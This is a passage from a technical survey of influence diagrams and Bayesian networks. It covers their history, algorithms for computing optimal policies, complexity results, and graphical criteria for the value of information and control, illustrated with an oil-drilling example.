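Reversing an arrow can enlarge the probability tables, because the two variables inherit each other's parents. Shachter's example is an HIV test. A person's risk behaviour affects whether she is infected, and her infection and the type of test both affect the result. If the analyst reverses the arrow from infection to result, the type of test becomes a parent of infection. The test doesn't affect whether she is infected, but the probability that she is infected, given a positive result, depends on how good the test was. Her risk behaviour becomes a parent of the result for a similar reason. If all four variables have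 two values each, the tables for infection and result grow from 6 numbers in total to 12.

The new graph also no longer shows that risk behaviour and test result are independent given infection. The reversal adds an arrow between them, and reversing the arrow between infection and result a second time would not remove it. The independence still holds in the probabilities, but a reader would have to compare them to find it, as with the repeated probability in Shenoy's decision tree. This loss is a reason to reverse arrows only when a calculation needs it.

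Once the company has the report, it can take a shortcut that Shachter calls evidence reversal. If the report is positive, the table for Report shrinks to two numbers, 0.8 with oil and 0.3 without. Multiplying them by 0.4 and 0.6 and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives a probability of 0.64 for oil and 0.36 for no oil. The company doesn't need to add an arrow from Report to Oil, because Report can no longer vary.

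An analyst can answer any query about a Bayesian network by repeatedly reversing arrows and deleting nodes that have no children and no bearing on the question, but this may take a long time. Pearl notes that updating probabilities in general networks is NP-hard, which means that a method that was fast on every network would also provide a fast way to solve a large class of problems for which nobody has one. Networks with few loops are much easier, and artificial intelligence researchers began with these.

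### From path analysis to Mr Holmes's alarm

The earliest graphs of this kind date from 1921, when the geneticist Sewall Wright drew arrows between causes and effects. He developed the idea into path analysis, which economists, sociologists and psychologists later took up. In 1961 the statistician I. J. Good used directed graphs for hierarchies of yes-or-no causes. SRI's diagrams came next, and Howard and Matheson's *Influence Diagrams* lists only three references, all to work by Howard or his SRI colleagues. In the early 1980s statisticians were using similar graphs, which they called recursive models, to break up large tables of counts. According to Pearl, all these people used the graphs mainly as compact descriptions of probability distributions and did their calculations with ordinary algebra.

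Pearl was working on a different problem. Many expert systems of the 1970s, programs that imitated a specialist's judgement, handled uncertainty with improvised scores because their designers thought that using real probabilities would mean specifying an impossible number of values. Pearl suspected that people must do something like probability calculations, and do them quickly. Nilsson, in *Questions and Answers*, a tribute to Pearl, traces the next step to a paper by the psychologist David Rumelhart on how people read. Readers use the letters to guess the word and the sentence to guess the letters, so inference runs both ways at once. Pearl thought that the links of a graph could carry messages in both directions, and that each node's probability could be updated using only messages from its neighbours. He first made this work in 1982, for trees.

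The following year Kim and Pearl, in *A Computational Model for Causal and Diagnostic Reasoning in Inference Systems*, extended the method to nodes with several causes. In their example, Alarm is a collider, like Sneezing, because either a burglary or an earthquake can set the alarm off. A neighbour telephones Mr Holmes to say that his burglar alarm is ringing, and as he drives home he hears on the radio that there has been an earthquake. The news makes a burglary less likely because it "explains away" the alarm.

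In their scheme, every link carries two sets of numbers, one for evidence coming down from causes and one for evidence coming up from effects. When the evidence at a node changes, updates spread outwards and stop at the edges of the network, so every node has its correct probability after a single pass. This works only if there is at most one path between any two nodes. Otherwise the same evidence could arrive by two routes and be counted twice.

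Kim and Pearl required arrows to run from cause to effect because people find probabilities easier to judge in that direction. SRI's analysts had drawn nature's trees for much the same reason, but nothing indicates that either group took the idea from the other. Kim and Pearl cite a 1973 decision analysis handbook from a Virginia consultancy as a source for Bayesian methods on trees, but they do not cite the SRI reports. That omission is weak evidence that the two groups worked separately.

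The name came a little later. Edward Purcell, Pearl's first graduate student, recalls in the same collection of tributes that Pearl asked him in 1985 whether he preferred "Bayes net" or "Bayesian network", and that he chose the second because it was more poetic. Pearl's 1988 book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* gave the theory of d-separation its standard form.

By then the two groups' work had begun to converge. Shachter compared his own method, developed from influence diagrams, with Pearl's message passing and a newer algorithm by the statisticians Steffen Lauritzen and David Spiegelhalter. He found that all three are the same algorithm on networks in which no node has more than one parent. They differ when nodes have several parents. Reversals can then add arrows that create more than one path between some nodes, even if the original network had no such loops.

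### Credit and influence

Two 2005 notes in the journal *Decision Analysis* seem to disagree about how much influence diagrams affected AI research. Pearl argues that graphs are useful because they represent probabilities in separate modules, can be built systematically, make independences explicit and allow efficient inference. Influence diagrams as first introduced had no formal basis for these features, he argues, and so had only a mild influence on research into automated reasoning. Researchers concentrated instead on Bayesian networks, which had the features by definition. In *The Influence of Influence Diagrams on Artificial Intelligence*, Boutilier (2005) finds that Howard and Matheson's article had a substantial impact on AI research.

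Shachter takes a third position, that Howard, Matheson and their colleagues were the first to describe the directed factorisation fully. This is compatible with Pearl's position, because someone can explain how to build a joint distribution from one table per node without having a test for every independence that follows. That test, d-separation, came later. Smith (1989), in *Influence Diagrams for Statistical Modelling*, supports both Shachter and Pearl. He presents his theorems as making Howard and Matheson's results rigorous and more general, so the two had results about independence in 1981, but those results still needed work. Shachter claims priority for the SRI group rather than influence, since he adds that the factorisation came to the attention of computer scientists and statisticians through Kim and Pearl, Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter, and Pearl's book.

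Pearl's point about inference needs more qualification, but it is right if "original" means 1981. Shachter traces the method of reversals to Howard and Matheson's 1981 paper and Olmsted's 1983 thesis, so the basic operation existed early. In 1981, however, its purpose was to prepare a diagram for conversion into a tree, and analysts did the calculation on the tree.

Pearl and Boutilier disagree partly because they have different kinds of work in mind. Pearl is concerned with automated reasoning, where a program has to work out what to believe. Boutilier stresses the influence diagram as a model for making decisions under uncertainty, and most of his references are to work on planning, processes that unfold over many decisions, and games between several agents. Influence diagrams could easily matter more to that work than to the study of belief. Horvitz also thought influence diagrams were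 well known in AI, and he and two colleagues had earlier named them, alongside belief networks, as a reason for the field's renewed interest in decision analysis. *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems*, by Henrion, Breese and Horvitz, treats influence diagrams and belief networks as a joint development.

The remaining disagreement is one of degree, between "mild" and "substantial", and it is hard to see what would settle it. All these witnesses also had a stake in the answer. Pearl was describing the success of his own invention. Shachter taught at Stanford, as Howard did, and had built his career on influence diagrams. Teachers have mostly followed Pearl's chronology. For example, *Probabilistic Reasoning with Bayesian Networks* (van der Gaag and Renooij, 2025), a set of lecture notes from Utrecht, dates the introduction of the framework to the late 1980s, more than ten years after the SRI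 report.

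## Computing the best policy from a diagram

A finished influence diagram contains all the information needed to find the best policy, but an analyst still has to calculate that policy. In 1981, analysts did this by turning the diagram into a decision tree. Later methods work on the diagram itself or on a structure built from it, and the most recent ones translate the diagram into a problem for general optimisation software.

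### Conversion to a tree

A tree shows events in the order the decision-maker observes them. Some arrows in a diagram run against this order, from a chance node she observes later, or never, to one she observes earlier. Shachter calls these arrows non-sequential, and the analyst must reverse them before drawing the tree. In the drilling diagram, the arrow from Oil to Report is non-sequential because the company sees the report first. Reversing it gives the probabilities already worked out for the tree.

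A larger diagram may have several non-sequential arrows, some of which she cannot reverse at first because another path joins the same two nodes. At least one is always reversible, so she can reverse them one after another until none remain. She then draws the tree and folds it back. Shachter notes that many people still prefer to solve their diagrams this way, but the tree is as large and repetitive as one drawn without the diagram.

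### Removing nodes one at a time

Shachter's *Evaluating Influence Diagrams* (1986) presents an algorithm that needs no decision tree. The algorithm removes nodes one by one without changing the best attainable expected utility. At the end only a utility node is left, and its value is that expected utility. The algorithm uses four operations, along with arc reversal.

A decision node or unobserved chance node with no children is called barren. The decision-maker's utility doesn't depend on it, so the analyst can delete it.

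A chance node *x* whose only child is a utility node can be averaged out. If *b* stands for the parents of *x*, and *a* for the utility node's other parents, the new utility table is

U′(a, b) = Σₓ P(x | b) × U(x, a)

The utility node inherits the parents of *x*. If *x* also has children that are not utility nodes, the analyst first reverses the arrows to them.

A decision *d* can go when its only child is a utility node and the decision-maker will know all of that node's other parents, *k*, when she chooses. The analyst finds the best option for each value of *k*:

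δ(k) = argmax_d U(d, k)

U′(k) = max_d U(d, k)

Here argmax means the option that gives the maximum. δ is the policy for that decision, so she writes it down before removing the node. Any observation that is not in *k* does not affect the choice.

Finally, two utility nodes can be merged by adding their tables:

U′(a, b) = U₁(a) + U₂(b)

Merging two nodes can produce a much larger table. If each node has three parents, all different and with two values each, two tables of 8 entries become one of 64. Shachter therefore advises delaying merging as long as possible.

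At each step, the algorithm deletes a barren node if there is one. Otherwise, it removes the latest decision if that decision meets the condition for removal. If not, it averages out a chance node that has at most one utility node as a child and that the decision-maker does not observe before the latest decision. If there is no such chance node, it merges utility nodes. This procedure solves any diagram that has no cycles and a definite order of decisions, provided the decision-maker forgets nothing.

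The drilling diagram has no barren nodes at the start. Drill cannot go yet, because Earnings has Oil as a parent and the company does not know about the oil when it chooses. Oil is therefore the first node to remove. The analyst reverses its arrow to Report and then averages it out, which makes Report a parent of Earnings:

| Report | Drill | Do not drill |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.64 × 100 + 0.36 × (−50) = 46 | 0 |
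| Negative | 0.16 × 100 + 0.84 × (−50) = −26 | 0 |

Drill now meets the condition, since the company knows Report, the only other parent of Earnings. The best choice in each row is the one with the larger number, so the best policy is to drill only after a positive report. This leaves Report, with a utility of 46 if it is positive and 0 if it is negative. Averaging over Report gives 0.5 × 46 + 0.5 × 0 = 23, the company's expected earnings under the best policy.

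The arithmetic is the same as for the tree, and switching methods doesn't help with a problem this small. In a larger problem, the analyst works with tables that each cover a few quantities instead of with every path through the tree. But reversals enlarge the tables, as the HIV example showed, and each reversal requires divisions. Shenoy's 1992 method avoids many of these divisions.

### Disguising utility as probability

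Cooper, in *A Method for Using Belief Networks as Influence Diagrams* (1988), found a way to solve influence diagrams with any algorithm for Bayesian networks. He replaces the utility node with a chance node *V* that is either true or false. The probability that it is true is the utility, rescaled to run from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best:

P(V = true | outcome) = (U − U_min) / (U_max − U_min)

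Each decision also becomes a chance node. The analyst sets it to each option in turn, as if she had observed it, and asks the network how probable *V* is given that option *d* and the evidence *e*. The answer converts straight back into expected utility:

EU(d | e) = (U_max − U_min) × P(V = true | d, e) + U_min

The best option is therefore the one that makes *V* most probable. In the drilling problem, utilities run from −50 to 100. *V* is certainly true if the company drills and finds oil, and certainly false if it drills and finds none. If it does not drill, *V* is true with probability 50 / 150, or one third. After a positive report, drilling raises this probability to 0.64, so the company should drill, with an expected utility of 150 × 0.64 − 50 = 46. After a negative report, drilling makes *V* true with probability only 0.16, for an expected utility of −26, so the company should not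 drill.

If several decisions remain, Cooper's procedure finds the best choice at each later decision for everything that might happen before it. He acknowledges that this amounts to building and solving a decision tree, although the computer does not have to store large tables of intermediate results.

The main benefit is the choice of algorithms, including approximate ones. Cooper imagines a disease that produces a visible finding through a complex network of bodily mechanisms. An exact method might take time exponential in the size of that network to compare the treatments. Random simulation can quickly estimate each treatment's expected utility, with an error that shrinks the longer it runs, but it works badly when there is a lot of evidence or the evidence was very unlikely.

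### Junction trees

Exact methods all perform an alternating series of averages and maximisations. For the drilling company the series is

Σ_Report max_Drill Σ_Oil P(Oil, Report) × U(Oil, Drill)

which the computer works out from right to left. To remove a variable, it multiplies together the tables that mention the variable and then sums or maximises over its values. The resulting table covers every other variable that appeared in those tables, so a bad order of removal can produce enormous tables.

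In *From Influence Diagrams to Junction Trees* (1994), Jensen, Jensen and Dittmer plan the whole calculation in advance. Their program first draws a line between any two parents of the same chance or utility node. It then removes the arrowheads, the utility nodes and the information links. Next it chooses an order for removing the variables and, as it removes each one, joins that variable's remaining neighbours to one another. The resulting groups of mutually joined variables are called cliques. The program arranges them in a tree, called a junction tree, so that any variable two cliques share is also in every clique between them. The calculation starts at the outer cliques, each of which passes the next clique a table of probabilities and a table of utilities covering only the variables the two share.

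In a Bayesian network without decisions, the program can remove the variables in any order, because the order of the sums does not affect the result. Decisions add maximisations, and swapping a sum with a maximisation generally changes the result. If the company maximised over Drill before averaging over Oil, it would be choosing as if it already knew whether there was oil. The program must therefore start by removing the variables that the decision-maker observes last or never. A junction tree that follows this rule is called strong.

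One of the paper's examples has 4 decisions and 12 chance nodes. Its strong junction tree has nine cliques, the largest with five variables. If every variable had two values, the largest table would have 32 entries, while a single table for all 16 variables would have 65,536. The method also needs fewer divisions than Shenoy's, since it divides only the tables that pass between cliques. Finding the best order for removing variables is NP-hard, so programs use rules of thumb.

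### Decision-makers who forget

The no-forgetting assumption makes policies larger with each decision. In a problem with ten yes-or-no decisions, each preceded by a yes-or-no test, the decision-maker reaches the last decision remembering ten test results and nine earlier decisions. Her policy for that decision needs an entry for each of 2¹⁹ combinations, more than half a million. Lauritzen and Nilsson drop the assumption in *Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information* (2001). In their limited-memory influence diagrams, the decision-maker knows only the variables that have information links into the decision she is making.

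Their example is a pig breeder who sells each pig after four months, for 1,000 Danish kroner if it is healthy and 300 if it has a certain disease. In each of the first three months, a vet tests the pig and can give it an injection for 100 kroner. The test detects the disease with probability 0.8 and correctly clears a healthy pig with probability 0.9. The breeder keeps no records, so he knows only the current month's result. He has four possible policies each month: always treat, never treat, treat if the test is positive, or treat if it is negative. A strategy is one policy for each of the three decisions, so there are 4³ = 64 strategies.

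Lauritzen and Nilsson search for a good strategy by single policy updating. The computer starts with any strategy, replaces one policy with the best one given all the others, and moves on to the next. It stops when a full round brings no improvement. In the example, it starts with random treatment, which is worth 644 kroner. Changing the third month's policy to treating after a positive test raises the value to 667. The same change in the second month raises it to 690, never treating in the first month raises it to 727, and a second round changes nothing.

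This is the best of the 64 strategies. A breeder with full records could earn 729 kroner, so forgetting costs him only 2. But single policy updating guarantees only a local optimum, a strategy that no change to a single policy can improve. In other problems, there may be a better strategy that requires changing two policies together.

An invented example shows how this can happen. One department of a company decides whether to build a pipeline and another decides whether to build a refinery, and neither knows the other's choice. The company's earnings are:

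| | Refinery | No refinery |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 10 | −4 |
| No pipeline | −20 | 0 |

Suppose both departments start by choosing at random, and the computer updates the refinery policy first. Building the refinery has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−20) = −5, and not building it has 0.5 × (−4) + 0.5 × 0 = −2, so the computer chooses not to build it. A pipeline without a refinery loses 4, so the computer rejects the pipeline too. It stops there, with a value of 0, because building either one alone would lose money, although building both would earn 10. If it had updated the pipeline policy first, it would have found the best strategy.

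The difficulty disappears if the refinery department knows whether there is a pipeline. Its best policy is then to build only if there is one, whatever the pipeline department's policy is, and the pipeline department can plan on that. *Evaluating Influence Diagrams using LIMIDs* (Nilsson and Lauritzen, 2000) gives the general condition. A decision has a policy that is best whatever the other policies are if the other decisions and their observations are d-separated from the utilities this decision affects, given the choice made and what the decision-maker knows when making it. The diagram is soluble if the computer can find such a decision, fix its policy, and repeat until no decisions remain. Updating each policy once in that order then gives an optimal strategy.

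Every ordinary influence diagram is soluble once the analyst draws all the information links that no forgetting implies. Nilsson and Lauritzen use this to solve ordinary diagrams with less work. They delete the links from observations that are not requisite, then update the policies from the last decision to the first. Their junction tree doesn't have to follow the order of the decisions, because the computer never maximises while combining tables. In an example with four decisions, the largest clique has four variables instead of the six in the strong junction tree. The computer usually passes more messages between cliques, but the size of the largest clique tends to matter more.

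### How hard the problem is

Cooper noted in 1988 that solving an influence diagram is NP-hard, like inference in a Bayesian network. Later results show which features make a diagram hard to solve. The most important is its treewidth, which is one less than the number of variables in the largest clique when the cliques are as small as possible. A chain of nodes has a treewidth of 1 however long it is, while a densely connected diagram has a large treewidth.

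Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon (2012) bring together the main results in *The Complexity of Approximately Solving Influence Diagrams*. A quantity is "bounded" if it stays below a fixed limit however large the diagram becomes.

| Type of diagram | Result |
|---|---|
| No forgetting | Exponential time in the worst case, since the last policy may need exponentially many entries |
| Limited memory, soluble, bounded treewidth | An efficient exact solution |
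| Limited memory, treewidth 2, at most three values per variable | NP-hard, even with at most one path between any two nodes |
| Limited memory, bounded treewidth, any number of values per variable | No useful guarantee from any fast approximation, unless P = NP |
| Limited memory, bounded treewidth, bounded number of values | A fast approximation to any chosen accuracy |

*Integer Programming on the Junction Tree Polytope for Influence Diagrams* (Parmentier et al., 2019) also cites a result that the problem remains NP-hard for trees in which every variable has only two values. So forgetting makes each policy smaller but can make the best combination of policies harder to find.

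The quality of an approximation is measured here by the ratio of the best expected utility to the one that an algorithm achieves, with utilities rescaled to run from 0 to 1 as in Cooper's method. If a diagram contains θ probabilities and utilities, no algorithm that always runs in polynomial time can guarantee a ratio below 2^θ, unless P = NP. For a diagram with ten such numbers, 2^θ is 1,024. However, if both the treewidth and the number of values per variable are bounded, an algorithm can come within a factor of 1 + ε of the best strategy in time polynomial in the size of the diagram and in 1/ε.

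These are worst cases, and many actual problems are easier. *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams* (Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon, 2011) tests an exact algorithm that keeps many partial strategies at once and discards any that another one dominates. The algorithm outperformed a leading earlier method on random problems with up to 150 variables and 10⁶⁴ possible strategies.

### Mixed-integer programming

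Recent work translates the diagram into a mixed-integer linear programme. This means maximising, under linear constraints, a weighted sum of variables, some of which must be whole numbers. Commercial programs that solve such problems have improved for decades, and users can add their own constraints, such as a budget.

Salo, Andelmin and Oliveira introduced one such translation, Decision Programming, in 2022. It has one variable for each path, where a path is a combination of values for all the chance and decision nodes. The variable is 1 if the strategy allows the path and 0 if it does not, and its weight is the path's probability times the path's utility. The drilling problem has eight paths, and the strategy of drilling only after a positive report allows four of them. Oil after a positive report contributes 0.32 × 100 = 32, and no oil after a positive report contributes 0.18 × (−50) =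 −9. The two paths without drilling contribute nothing, so the total is 23, as before.

The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of nodes, as in a decision tree. In January 2026, Terho, Oliveira and colleagues published a more compact version. It uses one variable for two paths that differ only in things no decision-maker observes, because such paths are either both allowed or both ruled out. In the drilling problem, the two paths with a positive report and drilling share one variable with a weight of 32 − 9 = 23, and the number of path variables falls from eight to four.

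They compared their formulation with Decision Programming and with Parmentier and colleagues' method, which builds the programme from a junction tree. The first test problem was the inspection and maintenance of a turbine, with two decisions and nine uncertain quantities, each divided into between two and six levels. In the second, an oil company chooses which of several geological tests to order before deciding whether to drill. The third concerns the water quality of a lake. They generated 50 random versions of each problem at each size and allowed an hour and 16 gigabytes of memory for each. With the solver's default settings, the average times were:

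| Problem | New formulation | Junction-tree method | Decision Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbine, 3 levels | 2.6 seconds | 42 seconds | Out of memory |
| Turbine, 6 levels | 1,111 seconds | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| Oil, 6 tests | 10 seconds | 804 seconds | 1,878 seconds |
| Oil, 7 tests | 107 seconds | None solved in an hour | None solved in an hour |
| Lake, 8 levels | 0.7 seconds | 588 seconds | None solved in an hour |
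| Lake, 10 levels | 1.7 seconds | None solved in an hour | None solved in an hour |

The savings come from using far fewer variables. For the turbine problem with six levels, Decision Programming needs about 90 million variables, while the new formulation needs about 70,000. Using more levels matters in practice because quantities such as wear are continuous, and dividing them coarsely can lead to worse advice.

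In the lake problem, the aim was to maximise the average utility of the worst 20% of outcomes, a risk measure called conditional value-at-risk. Methods that solve one decision at a time, such as Shachter's, generally work only for maximising expected utility. An observation that is useless for maximising expected utility may still matter for limiting risk, so the analyst can no longer safely delete its information link from the diagram.

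Terho and colleagues designed their formulation for diagrams with few decisions, no repeating pattern and many uncertain quantities that can each take many values. The turbine problem fits this description well. The new formulation was still the fastest on the oil problem, which does not fit because it has a decision for every test and only three or four values per quantity. The junction-tree method does better on problems that repeat the same pattern over time, such as the pig breeder's. It also did better on a version of the oil problem in which the company sees each test result before ordering the next. The size of the new formulation still grows exponentially with the number of decisions and observed quantities, and with eight geological tests it needed about 30 million variables and ran out of memory.

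## The value of information and the value of control

An analyst who can find the best policy for a diagram can also calculate the value of changing the diagram. She might add an information link, so that the decision-maker learns something before choosing, or let the decision-maker control a quantity that was previously left to chance. The value of the change is the maximum expected utility of the new diagram minus that of the old one.

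For a quantity *X* and a decision *D*, the value of information is

VoI(X) = max_π EU(π) with the link X → D − max_π EU(π) without it

where π stands for a policy. For the value of control, the decision-maker also chooses a new rule *g* for how *X* depends on its parents:

VoC(X) = max_π,g EU(π, g) − max_π EU(π)

Howard defined the value of information in 1966, and Shachter introduced the value of control twenty years later. If utilities are sums of money, each value is the most the decision-maker should pay for the information or control. Shachter and Heckerman (2010), in *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*, note that a difference in money values has the same meaning for a decision-maker whose risk aversion follows an exponential utility function.

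### Prices in the drilling problem

The drilling company's best expected earnings depend on what it can see and control:

| Situation | Best policy | Expected earnings |
|---|---|---|
| No report | Always drill | 10 |
| Report available | Drill after a positive report | 23 |
| Oil observed directly | Drill if there is oil | 40 |
| Oil under the company's control | Put oil there and drill | 100 |

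Without a report, drilling earns 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × (−50) = 10 on average, so the company drills. The report is therefore worth 23 − 10 = 13. This gain comes entirely from not drilling after a negative report. Half of all reports are negative, and drilling after one loses 26 on average, so the company saves an average of 0.5 × 26 = 13.

Seeing the oil directly is worth 40 − 10 = 30 to a company without the report, but only 40 − 23 = 17 to one that already has it. Decision analysts call this kind of perfect information "clairvoyance". Shachter points out that although clairvoyance doesn't exist, its value is an upper limit on the value of any information about the same quantity. The company should therefore never pay more than 30 for a survey of the oil, or more than 17 for a second survey if it already has the report.

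With the report available, control of the oil is worth 100 − 23 = 77. The report has the oil as a parent, so controlling the report means choosing how it depends on the oil. The best rule makes the report positive exactly when there is oil. Reading the report is then as good as seeing the oil, so control of its accuracy is worth 40 − 23 = 17, the same as clairvoyance. Shachter and Heckerman find the same equality for a sales forecast that a company reads before choosing its inventory, provided the forecast has as many possible values as the demand.

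Fixing the report at "positive" would be worthless, because a report that is positive whatever is underground carries no information. The company would be back to earning 10. Shachter and Heckerman call the value of setting a quantity to one fixed value the value of "do". For a forecast it is zero, since the company would do better to leave the forecast alone. Learning that an honest report is positive, by contrast, raises expected earnings to 46. Shachter and Heckerman make the same distinction with income tax. Being able to choose to pay no tax is good, but learning that you will pay none may mean you have lost your job.

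Free information can never lower the best expected utility, because the decision-maker can ignore it and follow her old policy. Its value depends on when it arrives, so a diagram with several decisions can have several values of clairvoyance for one quantity. The value of clairvoyance does not exist when the quantity depends on a decision not yet made, as the encephalitis patient's recovery depends on the treatment she chooses. Analysts avoid this problem by redrawing the diagram in Howard canonical form, which separates what a decision affects from the uncertainty it cannot affect.

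### Side effects and imperfect interventions

All these prices are right only if observing or controlling a quantity changes nothing else. David Matheson and James Matheson (2005), in *Describing and Valuing Interventions That Observe or Control Decision Situations*, call this ideal "purity". According to Horvitz, they had learned as consultants that observing or controlling something may have unintended effects on several parts of a problem, and that models usually leave these effects out. A seismic survey, for instance, might alert a rival, who bids up the price of the lease. The drilling diagram has no node for the lease, so the price of 13 for the report would then be too high.

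Shachter and Heckerman illustrate the danger of impure control with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for wealth and gets it through the death of his son. A diagram that turns wealth into a decision would overvalue the wish, because it has no arrow from the wish to the family's safety. They also give the more ordinary example of a system upgrade that fixes old bugs and introduces new ones.

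The analyst can add the missing arrows, as Shachter does for the patient's biopsy, which may itself cause severe complications. This takes work, but the Mathesons also give a way to estimate an intervention's value before extending the model.

They score imperfect interventions on a scale of quality from 0 to 1. They warn that a perfect intervention may be very valuable when a slightly worse one is not, so relying on the value of a perfect intervention can lead to bad advice. In the drilling problem, the survey's value also falls quickly as its accuracy drops. If the survey were right with probability 0.6, whether or not there is oil, drilling only after a positive report would earn 0.4 × 0.6 × 100 − 0.6 × 0.4 × 50 = 12. The survey would then be worth 2, compared with 30 for a perfect one.

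### Finding useless observations

The graph alone can show that some observations are worth nothing. Let U_D be the utility nodes downstream of the decision *D*, and let Pa(D) be everything the decision-maker observes before choosing. An observation *X* is not requisite if

X ⊥ U_D | (Pa(D) ∪ {D}) \ {X}

The symbol ⊥ means that the quantities after the bar d-separate *X* from U_D. When this holds, *X* gives the decision-maker no further information about any utility her choice can affect, once she has made that choice and knows her other observations.

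In the drilling diagram, the path Report ← Oil → Earnings is open, so the report is requisite. If the company also sees the oil, Oil blocks that path. Drill blocks the other path, Report → Drill → Earnings, so the report is no longer requisite. In Shachter's larger example, a process where each state depends only on the previous state and action, the decision-maker may remember the entire history, but only the current state is requisite for her next action.

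The minimal reduction is the diagram left after deleting the information links from all observations that are not requisite. When the company sees both the oil and the report, the minimal reduction keeps the link from Oil to Drill but not the link from Report to Drill.

Several links can be deleted at once if the graphical test shows that each is unnecessary. If d-separation shows that each of two observations is useless given the other, it also shows that the pair is useless. This doesn't hold for observations that are redundant only because of the particular probabilities. Suppose two surveys each reveal the oil perfectly. Given either one, the other is redundant, but losing both would cost the company 30. The graphical test ignores the probabilities and keeps both links, because an arrow runs from Oil to each survey and observing one survey does not block the path from the other through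 Oil to Earnings.

### What the graph can prove about information

Several researchers had shown that an observation that fails this test is worth nothing. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) proved that no test based on the graph alone can do better for diagrams with one decision. Their result covers any quantity *X* that is not downstream of the decision, with an information link added from *X* to the decision if there is none. If *X* is requisite in the resulting diagram, its value of information is positive for some choice of probabilities and utilities. Otherwise, its value is zero for every choice.

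The proof that a non-requisite observation has no value starts with any optimal policy. The decision-maker follows this policy as if she had seen one fixed value that the observation might have had, whatever its actual value. Given her choice and her other observations, the actual value makes no difference to the utilities she can affect, so she can do just as well without the observation.

For the other half, Everitt and colleagues have to choose probabilities and utilities that make a requisite observation valuable. Because the observation *X* is requisite, the graph must contain a directed path from the decision to a utility node and an open path from *X* to that node. If the open path has no colliders, *X* can be +1 or −1 with equal probability, with the nodes on the path copying its value and the utility equal to the decision multiplied by the copy. A decision-maker who sees *X* can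 match it and get a utility of 1, while one who does not see it has an expected utility of 0.

A path with a collider needs another step. Suppose *X* and *S* are independent fair coins with values of +1 or −1, the decision-maker sees their product *C* = *X* × *S*, and her utility is *D* × *S*. Neither *C* nor *X* alone tells her anything about *S*. If she sees both, she can multiply them to get *X* × *X* × *S* = *S*, then choose *D* = *S* for a utility of 1. A path with more colliders works the same way, with more products to multiply.

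This construction also shows that two observations can be valuable together even when neither is valuable alone. The drilling company's case is the opposite, because having the report makes a direct look at the oil less valuable.

### Why dependence is not enough

The construction is necessary because the failure of d-separation guarantees only that, for some numbers, the utility depends on the observation. That is not enough to make the observation valuable, since information has value only if it changes the choice. Suppose the seismic survey were right with probability 0.55, whether or not there is oil. A negative report would lower the probability of oil from 0.4 to about 0.35. Drilling pays whenever that probability is above one third, so the company would drill after either report, and the survey would be worth nothing. An observation that changes only the spread of the possible utilities,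 and not their average, also has no value to someone who maximises expected utility.

Nielsen and Jensen (1999) attempted a similar proof for diagrams with several decisions in *Welldefined Decision Scenarios*. Everitt and colleagues find two faults in it. Under Nielsen and Jensen's criterion, *X* is requisite if Pa(D) does not d-separate it from the utilities downstream. But Pa(D) includes *X* itself, and once *X* is known, there is nothing more to learn from it. Taken literally, the criterion therefore makes no observation requisite, not even a drilling report worth 13. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a program that predicts students' grades and sees which high school each student attended. The school is clearly informative, but it is not requisite under the criterion.

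The other fault is in the argument. Nielsen and Jensen took the utility's dependence on an observation to show that the observation was required, and the 0.55 survey is a counterexample to that step. Correcting the conditioning set would not have repaired this fault, which van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022) consider the more important of the two in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*.

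Even the correct theorem shows only that information can have value. The drilling graph is the same whether the survey is worth 13, 2 or nothing, so an analyst needs the probabilities and payoffs to tell these cases apart.

### A path test for control

Everitt and colleagues proved that, in a diagram with one decision, *X* has a positive value of control for some choice of probabilities and utilities exactly when the minimal reduction contains a directed path from *X* to a utility node. The minimal reduction is the diagram with its useless information links deleted. It was already known that *X* had to be an ancestor of a utility node, and they refined this condition by deleting those links first.

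In the drilling diagram, controlling the oil can be valuable because an arrow runs from Oil to Earnings. Controlling the report can be valuable because of the path Report → Drill → Earnings. If the company can see the oil, the minimal reduction has no link from Report to Drill, so this path disappears. Making the report more accurate is then worth nothing, because the company already earns 40.

Suppose there is no such path. No matter how the decision-maker changes *X*, she still has an optimal policy that ignores the non-requisite observations. Under that policy, changing *X* cannot affect any utility, so she gains nothing from it.

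If a path avoids the decision, Everitt and colleagues set *X* to 0 and have each later node on the path copy its value. Setting *X* to 1 then raises the utility by 1. If the path goes through the decision, they use *X* as a switch in the coin construction. The decision-maker receives the observation it needs only when *X* is 1, so control of *X* again raises the best expected utility from 0 to 1.

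Unlike the information test, the control test works only if the arrows run from cause to effect. An analyst could reverse the arrow between Oil and Report without changing any joint probability, but the path Report → Oil → Earnings would then imply that the company could create oil by altering the report.

### Several decisions

When a diagram has several decisions, deleting one useless link can reveal that another is useless. Suppose the drilling company will see the oil before it drills, but must first decide whether to commission a free survey, and can consult a geological map when making that first decision. The survey's result is not requisite for the drilling decision, so the analyst deletes the link between them. The survey decision then has no path to Earnings, so the map is useless too. The analyst continues until every remaining link is requisite. The order of deletion does not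 affect the final diagram.

Van Merwijk and colleagues proved that this procedure is complete for soluble diagrams, which include all those with no forgetting. The procedure keeps a link from a chance node to a decision exactly when observing that node would be valuable for the decision under some choice of probabilities and utilities.

The coin construction is not enough to prove this. Suppose two successive decision-makers can both observe a coin *X*, and the utility depends on whether the later one's choice matches it. The earlier decision-maker does not need to observe the coin, because the later one can match it alone.

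Van Merwijk and colleagues solve this by giving the later decision a second task. Two binary digits are drawn at random, and the earlier choice determines which of them the later decision-maker sees. She must name a position and the digit in it. She earns 1 if the digit is right and another 1 if the position matches *X*. She can be sure of both only if the digit she sees is in the position that matches *X*, so the earlier decision-maker has to look at the coin. If he does, they earn 2; otherwise they can expect at most 1.75. For longer sequences of decisions, the proof arranges such tasks in a tree.

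The theorem excludes links from earlier decisions, because such a link can pass the graphical test and still have no value. In the example of the company with a pipeline department and a refinery department, a link from the pipeline decision to the refinery decision passes the test, since the pipeline affects earnings. But the company can decide in advance to build both, and it earns 10 with or without the link. The link only makes the best strategy easier for an algorithm to find. Van Merwijk and colleagues left the value of control with several decisions to future work.

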